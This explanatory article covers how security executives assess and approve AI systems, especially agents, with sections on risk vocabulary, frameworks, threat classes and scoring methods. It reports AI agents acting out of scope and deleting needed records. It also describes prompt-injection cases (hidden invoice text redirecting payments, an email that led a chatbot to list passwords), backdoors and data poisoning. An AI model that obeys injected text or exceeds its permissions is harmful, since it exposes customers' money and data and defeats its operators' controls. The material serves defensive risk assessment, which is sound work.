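# How security executives assess the risks of machine learning systems and decide whether to deploy them

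## What does a chief information security officer decide about AI?

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's information and systems. The title dates from 1995, when the bank Citicorp gave it to Steven Katz after a serious hacking incident. Other banks followed, then large companies, and US law now requires federal agencies to have a senior information security officer. The job covers security policy, rules about who can log in to what, the response to attacks, and compliance with security regulations. In recent years, it has also included answering colleagues from every department who ask whether they can safely use an AI product.

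A chief information security officer assesses a machine learning system, which is a trained model together with the data, software, permissions and people around it. A bank's credit-scoring model, which returns a number, is part of one such system. Another is an AI agent, in which a language model takes actions through software tools, often in many steps without a person approving each one. An agent can log in to other software and move money or delete files.

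The head of claims at an insurer might ask the CISO to approve an agent that reads incoming emails, looks up the customer's policy and pays small claims by itself. Whether the CISO has the authority to approve it depends on the company, and surveys of the role are less clear about this than their headline figures suggest.

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026, at organisations with annual revenue of US$1 billion or more. Forty-nine per cent said their organisation had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. That is a low share for organisations of this size, but some organisations without a CISO presumably give the same work to a head of security with a different title.

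AI is now part of the CISO's job. For Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era*, researchers at Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries in July and August 2025, and 96% said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk, which sells security software to CISOs, concludes that they are the de facto AI policy leaders of their organisations. The figure doesn't establish that, because only CISOs answered, they described their own duties, and "responsible" can mean many things; Splunk's shorter summary uses "oversee" instead. The full report also describes CISOs as members of cross-department committees that vet proposed uses of AI, which is less than having the power to approve or reject those uses themselves. The committees ask which models a product uses, how the vendor trained them and whether they can update themselves.

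### Neighbouring roles

Many CISOs report to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the organisation's technology and whose success depends on delivering systems on time and keeping them working. Others report to the chief executive, and some report directly to the board. Some argue that CISOs shouldn't report to the CIO because they may have to recommend delaying their own boss's project, which is a conflict of interest. However, the CIO controls the budget and staff needed to fix the problems the CISO finds.

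At the insurer, the CIO would have to connect the agent to the policy database and keep it running. A chief AI officer, a newer post that most companies still lack, would want to know whether the agent is a good use of the technology and whether other departments could copy it. The chief risk officer would treat the agent as one risk among many. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places cybersecurity beside financial, legal, operational, privacy, reputational and other risks. It gives enterprise risk officers the task of putting all the ratings on one scale, because a "high" in one business unit may be a "moderate" in another. The head of claims is the business owner, the manager who asked for the agent and who benefits if it works and gets the customers'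 complaints if it doesn't.

Deloitte advises companies to name a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for every significant use of AI. It also recommends specifying who can approve deployment, who can pause or restrict the system, and whom to consult or inform. Under this plan, the CISO helps define the security controls and the triggers for escalation "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". Deloitte's recommendation isn't evidence of how companies behave, but it shows how Splunk's 96% figure can be true and still misleading, because a CISO can be responsible for AI risk across the whole company without being the person who approves the claims agent.

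CISOs more often settle narrower, more technical questions themselves: which accounts and data the agent may reach, what it must log, and who is alerted when it misbehaves. Deloitte expects access to become central as agents spread. Security teams used to ask who can access what, but with agents they have to ask who or what can access it, when, and on whose behalf.

### Who says yes

US federal agencies write the division of labour down, which makes it easy to inspect. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, or CMS, the agency that runs the large federal health insurance programmes, requires an "authorization to operate" for every information system in production. The business owner's team assembles a package of documents. It includes:

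- a security and privacy plan
- the assessors' report on the strengths and weaknesses of the controls
- a list of open findings with completion dates
- a risk assessment and a privacy assessment
- a contingency plan that staff have rehearsed

Specialists in development, cyber risk and privacy review the package. It then goes to the CISO and then the CIO, who consults the CISO and the senior privacy official before granting or denying the authorisation. The CIO may not delegate this decision. An authorisation usually lasts three years, but a major change, such as a software upgrade or a new way of processing the data, requires reassessment.

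The process follows NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), but the principle appears in earlier federal text. Tenable's *SECURITY AUTHORIZATION*, a security vendor's copy of that text, describes authorisation as a management decision in which a senior official explicitly accepts the risk. That official either oversees the budget for the systems or is responsible for the operations they support.

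A good reason for this arrangement is that a CISO who decided alone would probably refuse too much. CISOs take the blame for breaches and get little credit for a faster claims department, and they have even more reason to refuse where the law can hold them personally liable. A business owner, however, may too readily accept risks that fall on customers or other departments. CMS addresses this by giving the decision to the CIO and having the business owner make the case. Private companies can assign the decision differently, and some give the CISO a veto.

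### The possible answers

Whoever decides, the request for the claims agent can end in several ways:

- The insurer approves the agent as the claims department proposed it.
- It approves with conditions, for instance that the agent pays nothing above $500 without a person's approval and that the project team closes two open findings by March.
- It limits the agent to a trial, say fifty customers for six weeks, with an employee confirming each payment.
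- It refuses.
- The CISO passes the residual risk, with a written recommendation, to someone who has the authority to accept it.

Under CMS's procedure, the CIO either authorises a system or denies it authorisation, with no option for a trial. Conditions come through the list of open findings, which the agency keeps tracking after the system is live. This may be enough for ordinary software, but it seems less suited to an agent, whose behaviour is hard to predict from documents, because a trial would produce the evidence that the decision needs.

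Refusing to approve an AI system can also create risk, because staff may turn to tools that nobody has approved, a practice known as shadow AI. The CISO then has to manage the risk of those tools without any controls on their use.

When a CISO escalates a risk, someone more senior decides how to respond, but the risk stays with the CISO's organization. Escalation is easy to confuse with risk transfer, which shifts a risk to another party through insurance, outsourcing or a contract. Transfer is one of the four responses that CMS lists, along with avoiding, mitigating and accepting the risk.

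### The vocabulary of risk

These decisions rest on a handful of terms, and several of them mean different things to different executives. Risk itself is the worst offender. The glossary entry for NIST's *risk* collects more than twenty definitions from the agency's own publications. Most of them make risk a function of two things, the harm that would follow if an event occurred and the likelihood that it will occur. In its simplest form:

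exposure = likelihood × impact

If the insurer thinks fraudsters have a 50% chance each year of tricking the agent into paying false claims, and that they would take $400,000 if they succeeded, its expected loss is $200,000 a year.

Quinn and colleagues start from another definition of risk in the same glossary, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers gains as well as losses. They count failing to pursue an opportunity as a risk that an enterprise should identify. The head of claims can therefore be correct, in the enterprise sense, that not deploying the agent is a risk, while the CISO, who is using the security sense, takes the argument as a sales pitch.

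A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less damaging, such as the insurer's rule that an employee must approve any payment above $500. Quinn and colleagues warn against confusing security controls, which protect systems and the information in them, with internal controls, which give a board and its managers reasonable assurance that the enterprise will meet its objectives. A finance director who asks whether "the controls" are working may mean internal controls.

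Inherent risk is the risk before controls apply, which is the $200,000 a year if the agent could pay any sum to anyone. Residual risk is what remains once controls are in place. With the $500 limit, fraudsters might still get small false claims through. If the insurer estimates that loss at $20,000, with the same 50% likelihood, the residual risk is $10,000 a year. Organisations rarely observe inherent risk because they have nearly always taken some precautions already, so Quinn and colleagues mostly write of "current risk" instead. CMS uses a similar-sounding term, "inherited" risk, for risks that come from outside dependencies such as third-party systems. An insurer that rents its language model from a vendor would have many of these.

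NIST's *Risk Appetite* defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation is willing to accept in its pursuit of value. The insurer's board might state that it will accept up to $50,000 a year in fraud through automated payments, but no leak of medical records. Many boards seem not to have set such definite limits. The group CISO of a large Japanese financial company told Deloitte that in many organisations no one has clearly defined the appetite for cyber risk, or how to calculate and track it. Without a defined appetite, a CISO can estimate the residual risk carefully but has no limit to compare it with.

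Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, to proceed despite a stated residual risk. For example, the head of claims might sign a statement accepting the $10,000 exposure for twelve months. CMS describes acceptance as the right response when mitigation would cost more than the potential impact of the risk. Read literally, that rule leaves out likelihood. Suppose a further control costs $60,000 a year and would prevent a $400,000 loss that the insurer expects once in twenty years. The rule implies buying the control because the impact exceeds the cost, but the exposure is only $20,000 a year. Many sensible managers would accept that risk unless a single $400,000 loss would do the company lasting damage.

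All this goes into a risk register. The template from Quinn and colleagues has a row for each risk, with a description, category, likelihood, impact, exposure, response, response cost, owner and status. The insurer might enter the risk that fraudsters induce the claims agent to pay false claims, with a high likelihood, a low impact, a payment limit as the response, the head of claims as the owner and a status of open. The owner column probably matters most for what happens next, since it names the person accountable for keeping the risk within the enterprise's requirements.

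The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The reason given in the order's text, as quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), is that today's systems far exceed what the old term envisaged. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves existing regulations and contracts as they are, so "SI" in a recent federal document covers the same systems as "AI" in an older one.

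### Four kinds of framework

CISOs can take these terms and procedures from shared risk frameworks, which governments, standards bodies and industry groups publish. These documents give different organisations and roles a common vocabulary or method for handling risk. They serve at least four different purposes, though all are called frameworks.

A governance process sets out who does what and in which order. At the insurer, it would settle who keeps the list of AI systems, who reviews the claims agent, who signs off on it, and when it is reviewed again. It usually contains little about what an attacker might do, so the security team also needs a threat catalogue, which lists known ways that systems of this type fail or are attacked. The team can then check which of these apply to an agent that reads strangers' emails.

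A control catalogue lists protective measures, such as the payment limit, the activity log and the restricted database account. The team still has to choose among hundreds of entries, most of them irrelevant to the case. A certifiable standard sets requirements that an outside auditor can check, and a company that passes receives a certificate to show customers and regulators. These requirements commonly concern how a company manages its systems in general, so the certificate is weak evidence that this agent, with these permissions, will resist fraud.

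Some publications serve two of these purposes at once, and a company that reports having "adopted a framework" could mean any of them. An insurer with only a threat catalogue may know twenty ways its claims agent could go wrong but have no one responsible for deciding whether to accept those risks. If it has only a governance process, someone signs off on a risk that no one has described.

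## Which threats do machine learning systems add?

An organisation that deploys a machine learning system still has all its ordinary security problems. Criminals can steal the password to the insurer's policy database or break into a server that nobody has updated. The system adds weaknesses because a model's behaviour comes from data as well as from rules a programmer wrote. People who can change the data, or choose what the model reads, can influence what it does. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning.

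NIST publishes a taxonomy of the threats that machine learning systems add. The newest version, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is a draft of 9 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 18 December. It updates the March 2025 edition of the same title, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) defined the main classes of attack. Both versions sort attacks by the kind of model, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new draft concentrates on AI agents and indexes attacks on them separately.

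The attacker's capabilities are probably the most useful of these headings for a CISO, because an organisation can often remove a capability, for instance by limiting who may add to the training data, but can do little about what criminals want.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Suppose the insurer also has a model that scores photographs of damaged cars for signs of fraud. A fraudster could alter the pixels of a photograph until the score falls below the level that triggers an investigation, and the insurer would pay a false claim.

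The attacker needs to control the input and work out which change to it will succeed. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate that change. Otherwise, the attacker can submit variations and watch the results, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find an input that fools it and try that input on the real one, because the same input often fools both.

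Criminals seem to use much cruder methods. ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the 2025 taxonomy describes, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Limiting the number of queries is an obvious defence against the calculated attacks, but it does not stop disguises such as wigs.

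### Data poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker adds or alters some of the training data, or tampers with the labels, the training code or the model itself. Many models learn from public data, which makes poisoning easier. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. In an early demonstration, researchers attacked a spam filter with junk emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real messages. The owner will usually notice an attack like this because the model's accuracy drops.

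A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally unless it encounters a trigger that the attacker has trained it to respond to. In BadNets, the first published attack of this type, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

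The insurer could be vulnerable if it retrains its fraud model on settled claims. A gang might submit dozens of small, genuine claims whose photographs share an odd detail, such as a particular sticker on the bumper. The insurer pays them and records them as genuine, and the model learns to associate the sticker with genuine claims. The gang then puts the sticker on large false claims. The insurer loses money on these, and it also loses the use of the model until someone finds the gang's claims and retrains the model without them. Routine accuracy tests would probably miss the problem, because few test photographs contain the sticker.

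### Model extraction and recovery of training data

Two further kinds of attack extract information from a model, and the attacker may need only the ability to query it and read the answers.

In model extraction, the attacker collects enough of a model's answers to infer how it works or to train an imitation of it. The organisation loses any commercial advantage the model gave it, and may also lose some security, because the attacker can practise evasion on the copy without being observed. Researchers trained an imitation of an email protection system sold by the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned from it to get past the real one.

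An attacker who recovers a model's training data exposes the people in the records. The attacker may reconstruct the features of a record or get a generative model to repeat passages of its training text. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given person's record was in the training set. If an insurer trained a model solely on the claims of cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was in the data would disclose a cancer diagnosis. Encryption during training doesn't prevent these attacks, because the information leaks through the finished model's answers.

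These attacks bring the insurer privacy complaints, regulatory trouble and the cost of notifying customers. The insurer may find out about an attack late, since the attacker's queries can look like ordinary use.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a threat specific to language models, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system, so access to the chat window is enough. The attacker might get a customer-service chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions or to produce material that its developer has tried to block. Getting a model to produce blocked material is often called jailbreaking.

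In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email, a PDF or an image. The attacker needs no account with the organisation and no direct access to its systems. For example, a claimant could send the insurer a repair invoice with a line of white text on a white background, stating that a manager has approved the claim and that the money should go to a different account. The model would read this line even though an employee who opened the invoice would not see it.

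This works because a language model receives the organisation's instructions, the user's request and the document's contents as one sequence of text. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and train the model to respect the marks, but the model may still follow instructions that appear elsewhere in the text. The 2025 taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under loss of service, wrong outputs and breaches of privacy.

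### What agents change

In a chatbot that only writes summaries, a successful prompt injection produces a bad summary, which an employee may catch. The same injection can make the claims agent send a payment. The agent uses its own valid account, so the payment system treats the request as a routine one from an authorised user. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

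Before agents, a stranger emailing the insurer could at most try to deceive an employee or get someone to open a malicious file. Now the text of the email can be enough for an attack, because an agent with access to customer records reads it and acts on it. The attack can also go beyond payments. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) describes earlier research in which a web page, loaded into a language model with access to other programs, let an attacker run code on the underlying system. Other researchers did the same with an image.

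The possible loss therefore depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Suppose two agents obey the same hidden sentence. One can read a single customer's policy and pay up to $500, and the other can read every policy and send email outside the company. The insurer might write off the first incident as a small fraud, but the second could require it to notify every customer.

An agent also has more parts to defend than a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides agent security into the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the tools, and the "harness", the software that runs the model step by step and connects it to those tools. A CISO who asks only whether the vendor's model is secure covers just the first of these parts.

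Agents can also do damage without an attacker. An agent told to tidy a database may delete records that someone still needs. The more an agent is permitted to do, the more damage it can cause through either a mistake like this or an injection attack.

### Models and connectors from outside

Few insurers train their own language models. Most rent one from a vendor or download one and adapt it, so they depend on work they can't fully inspect. A downloaded model may contain a backdoor. Adapting the model with clean data doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues describe some that are designed to survive that step. Suppliers, or intruders in their systems, can also add malicious code.

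The insurer can inspect less of a rented model and has less control over changes to it. The vendor may replace the model with a newer version that responds differently to the same email. The project team's March tests may then be of little use in predicting how the agent behaves in June.

Connectors are software that links an agent to an inbox, a calendar or a database. They often hold login credentials, which whoever controls the connector may be able to use. They also feed text to the model, so a malicious or carelessly written connector can deliver an injection. An employee who adds a free calendar connector to the claims agent may have given the connector's unknown author both login credentials and a way to inject instructions.

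### Leaks through shadow AI

The threats so far all involve an attacker, but employees can also leak data themselves. Someone at the insurer who wants a quick summary might paste a customer's whole file into a chatbot on a personal account. The vendor may store the text and, depending on the settings, use it for training. The insurer then depends on the security of a company it has no contract with.

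Grosse and Ebert, an independent researcher and an academic at a Swiss university of applied sciences, tried to measure how common risky chatbot use is. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample close to representative by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. After removing people who answered too fast or failed a quality check, the researchers had 906 regular users, of whom 601 used chatbots at work. Among those 601:

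- 39% had given a chatbot material they hadn't created themselves, such as a document from outside
- 24% had connected a chatbot to another program, such as office software, a calendar or email
- 12% had done both
- 19% never removed sensitive details before entering text, while 29% said they never used chatbots with sensitive information

The 12% matter most for indirect prompt injection, because the attack needs both outside content and a connected program. Sharing passwords or bank details was much less common, and more than nine in ten work users said they never did it. Of all 906 regular users, 54% didn't know vendors could use their data to improve a model.

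These figures cover chatbot use at work whether or not the employer had approved it, so they don't measure shadow AI. They are also self-reported, and some people won't recognise what they typed as sensitive. Still, if a company with 5,000 regular chatbot users behaved like this sample, about 600 of them would have made an injection possible, and the CISO would probably be unaware of more than half of those users.

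### Why a patch is not enough

Programmers can usually find and correct the faulty code behind an ordinary software bug, and the attack stops working once customers install the patch. Sometimes engineers can prevent a whole class of attack. Databases were often vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Sending commands and user data separately prevents this attack when done properly. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data.

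A developer who learns of a new injection or evasion attack can train the model on examples of it or add a filter. This blocks the known examples and many similar ones, but the attacker can search for others that still work. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each one. Tramèr's group advises researchers to design new attacks against each proposed defence rather than test it only against well-known ones.

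Some methods have held up better. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. This makes a model harder to fool, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other techniques can guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change under small alterations of a specified kind. These guarantees are useful for photographs, but a "small alteration" is hard to define for a fraudulent email, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning.

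Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI and proved that no set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. Gödel's theorem implies that, for any fixed method of checking mathematical proofs, some truths can't be proved. The proof about guardrails doesn't establish how hard the successful prompts are to find, so a filter that stops most attackers may still be worth its price. NIST (2026) presented the proof in June as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

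The insurer therefore has reason to use controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. The $500 limit is such a control if the payment system enforces it, because the limit then holds even if the hidden text misleads the model.

### How often do these attacks happen?

Researchers have published thousands of papers on attacks, but there are few good figures on how many organisations have suffered one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues made an early attempt to find out in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners. The researchers recruited participants, mostly in the United States and Europe, through their own contacts and online communities.

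The survey is known for a figure of 16% "exposure", which is easy to misread. It appears in the discussion, while the results give 17.3%, or 24 people. Both refer to practitioners who said they had encountered any circumvention of an AI-based workflow, product or system. When the researchers asked what had happened:

- five described attacks on machine learning, which is 3.6% of the sample
- six described data breaches that may have had nothing to do with a model
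- four described ordinary security incidents, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency
- nine gave no usable description

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents questioned whether anyone had caused them on purpose. The most detailed case was a poisoning attack by insiders. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work.

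These practitioners' fears were also fairly ordinary. Grosse and colleagues asked them about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning any specific attack. They counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, against 35 of conventional security problems and 52 of data, a loose category that included leaks and the difficulty of sharing data safely. Of the specific attacks, poisoning worried people most. Those who dismissed it often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, which is a good reason if it's true. The survey didn't cover prompt injection, so its results are of little use in assessing the claims agent.

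More recent academic evidence is thinner. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, though not necessarily attacks. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about these threats, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. That fits the common complaint that model builders leave security to others, but the researchers ran six statistical tests on only twelve people, so the results can't establish it.

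In a separate part of the study, fifteen students tried two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Nine had previously learned about attacks on websites from such exercises, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. Companies that hire students like these for security jobs may have to teach them the subject.

Surveys about agents give much higher figures. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for an August 2026 report. Mascellino (2026) reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 29% of respondents said an agent's out-of-scope action had measurably harmed their organisation, and another 36% said they had caught one before it did damage. The harms included data exposure, disruption, financial consequences and damage to reputation, according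 to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

EMA produced the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents and benefits if buyers are alarmed. According to TechInformed, the survey covered only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents. The 65% also covers more than attacks, and would presumably include an agent that misunderstood its task and opened a folder it should not have.

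The true share could still be higher, because many respondents weren't in a position to know. Mascellino reports that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily reconstruct what a given agent had done over the past 30 days. Only 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work, during which a claims agent could make many payments. In its own announcement, Cequence instead emphasised that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% restricted agents to the minimum.

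Attacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI are different from attacks on AI systems, though headline writers often mix the two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026. These attacks increase the danger to every system the insurer has, including the servers and accounts its agent depends on.

Incident data may improve. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

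## How is a threat turned into a risk rating?

A CISO needs to know how much a threat such as prompt injection matters for a particular system. To work that out, the security team carries out a risk assessment and rates each way the system could cause a loss. The rating may be a word such as "high", a score from 1 to 25 or a sum of money.

The example here is a fictional retailer with made-up figures. It wants to deploy an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up order records and sends replies. The assistant runs on a language model that the retailer rents from a vendor.

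### The steps of an assessment

The team starts by listing the model and its version, the email connector, the order database, the accounts the assistant uses and the people who maintain it. The team can't rate a component it doesn't know about, and nearly half the respondents to the EMA survey lacked a reliable inventory of their agents.

The team then decides what to assess. The retailer can't inspect how the vendor trained the model, so the team leaves the training out and records its trust in the vendor as an assumption. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to assess the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. This includes finding out where a person has to approve an action and what enforces that rule. If the design calls for an employee to check every reply, but employees actually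 approve replies two hundred at a time, the check provides little protection.

Next, the team classifies the data and the permissions. Microsoft's *AI risk assessment*, a guide for organisations that already have a security programme, suggests five levels of severity, from informational to critical. It lists models that take in sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high", so two careful assessors could classify the retailer's assistant differently. For permissions, the main question is whether the assistant's account can read one customer's orders or everyone's.

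The team can now list the steps in each attack path. For example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, the model follows them, the assistant looks up other customers' orders, and its reply sends those orders outside the company. Writing out the steps shows where controls could block the path, and blocking any one step is enough. If the account can read only the orders of the customer who wrote in, the assistant can't retrieve other customers' orders, whatever the model does. The list should also include accidents, such as the assistant confusing two customers with the same name.

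For each path, the team estimates the likelihood and the impact, then reduces these estimates to account for the controls. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) recommends an older checklist for judging a control: whether it is present, whether it works without errors, whether it achieves what the security policy intends, and whether people follow the procedure. The team can easily count a control twice by choosing a low likelihood with the control in mind and then reducing it again because the control exists.

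The team enters the residual risk in the risk register, along with the assumptions behind it. Without those assumptions, nobody will know to revisit the rating when the vendor replaces the model.

### Scores on a scale

The quickest way to estimate likelihood and impact is to choose a level for each from a short ordinal scale, where "high" ranks above "medium" by an undefined amount. A risk matrix combines the two scales in a grid, with a rating in each cell.

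Microsoft's guide includes a starter matrix for five attacks. It rates model extraction as high in likelihood and low in impact, and poisoning as low in likelihood and high in impact. Likelihood depends on how available the model is to an attacker and how available attack techniques are. An organisation can reduce the likelihood by restricting access to the model, limiting the rate of queries and keeping the supporting systems up to date. Microsoft gives no data to support the five ratings and suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and adversarial testers meet to fill in their own matrix.

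The retailer would have to do this because the starter matrix has no row for prompt injection. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) presented the framework about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few companies were connecting language models to their inboxes.

Breier and colleagues built a more elaborate scoring method. It covers 31 factors, such as the quality of data labelling, the robustness of the model and the handling of backups. The assessor values each asset from 1 to 100, rates from 0 to 5 how relevant each factor is to it, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the organisation has implemented the factor. Each factor also has a fixed weight, from 0 to 5, for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity or availability. For any one asset and one of those properties:

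weight of a factor = (fixed weight × relevance) ÷ (sum of these products for all factors)

protection score = sum of (weight × implementation)

In the paper's worked example, two factors help prevent breaches of the first asset's confidentiality. Their products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 5 = 20, so their weights are 4/24 = 0.17 and 20/24 = 0.83. An organisation that had fully implemented the first factor and half implemented the second would score 0.58.

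A team can use these scores to see which improvement would help most, and Breier and colleagues add a formula for comparing the gain with the cost. However, the calculation doesn't include how often attacks happen, so it measures protection more than risk. The weights also add up to one however few controls there are, so an asset with little protection can score highly. The second asset in the example has only one relevant control, which contributes just 1 out of 5 to preventing loss of availability, but implementing it fully gives the asset a perfect score.

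Breier and colleagues demonstrated the method on this invented case, with three factors and four assets. They didn't test it in a real organisation.

### Threat modelling

Scoring methods are of limited use if the team has missed an important threat. Threat modelling is a structured search for threats. STRIDE, a well-known threat-modelling checklist for ordinary software, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

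*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapted the checklist to machine learning. Tampering now includes poisoning the training data, and information disclosure includes recovering that data from the model. Elevation of privilege, which in ordinary software might mean gaining an administrator's rights, here means getting past the model's safety training. The assessor maps how data flows through the system, marks the boundaries where trust is uncertain, and works through the six categories at each boundary.

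STRIDE-AI adds a search for threats but still produces an ordinal score. After the search, the assessor multiplies each threat's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. An attack that needs significant resources and has no public tools gets a likelihood of 1, and one that a beginner can carry out with automated tools gets a 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and below 6 is low.

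Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried it on a chatbot similar to the retailer's. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, and it answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customer emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each three times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned task, revealed its confidential instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers.

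The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. One hostile email contained instructions to make a customer an administrator and print the user database, and the chatbot replied that it had done so and listed names and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then stripped formatting from incoming documents and put markers around each email to show that it was content, not instructions. The success rate fell to 15%. They lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 and left the impact at 5, so the score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

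The drop in successful attacks is large, but the drop in the score depends on judgement. The likelihood scale describes the tools and skill an attacker needs, and it has no rule for converting a 15% success rate into a 2. An assessor who chose a likelihood of 3 would have reached a score of 15, which is still high. The impact rating is also debatable. The paper doesn't describe any tool that would have let the chatbot change access rights, so its reply about the administrator may have been only text. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they have only one case study, in a test environment, and that different analysts might score it differently.

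### Estimates in money

The best-known method for estimating the two parts of an expected loss, its likelihood and its cost, is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the standard that defines its terms, divides likelihood into the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds:

loss events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

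If the retailer expects one serious attempt every two years, each with a 10% chance of success, it should expect 0.05 leaks a year, or roughly a 5% chance of one.

The Open Group lists six forms of loss that can contribute to the cost: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement of assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. Some follow directly from the attack, and others arise when customers or regulators react to it. The retailer might estimate $400,000 for investigating a leak and notifying customers, $600,000 in fines, and $1,000,000 in lost business, for a total of $2,000,000.

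The expected loss is then 5% of $2,000,000, or $100,000 a year. Suppose a control that costs $30,000 a year would cut the chance of a leak by 80%, to 1%. It would save $80,000 a year, so the retailer should buy it. The result is different if the team has overestimated the likelihood:

| Yearly chance of a leak without the control | Expected loss | Saving from the control | Saving minus the $30,000 cost |
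|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 1.875% | $37,500 | $30,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $16,000 | –$14,000 |

The break-even annual chance of a leak is $30,000 ÷ (0.8 × $2,000,000), or 1.875%, which is about one leak every 53 years. The control saves the retailer money on average only if leaks are more likely than that.

The retailer's own history can't settle that. Three years without a leak would be likely at either rate, with a chance of 86% if the yearly likelihood of a leak is 5% and 97% if it is 1%. There is little evidence from other companies either. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses 31 public events as evidence of the size of losses, including the $575 million settlement over the 2017 Equifax data breach. None of the 31 is an insurance claim involving an AI agent, and the proposal expressly doesn't use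 them to estimate how often losses happen. Banks have had the same trouble with ordinary attacks. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, as chief information security officer of JP Morgan, described modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess".

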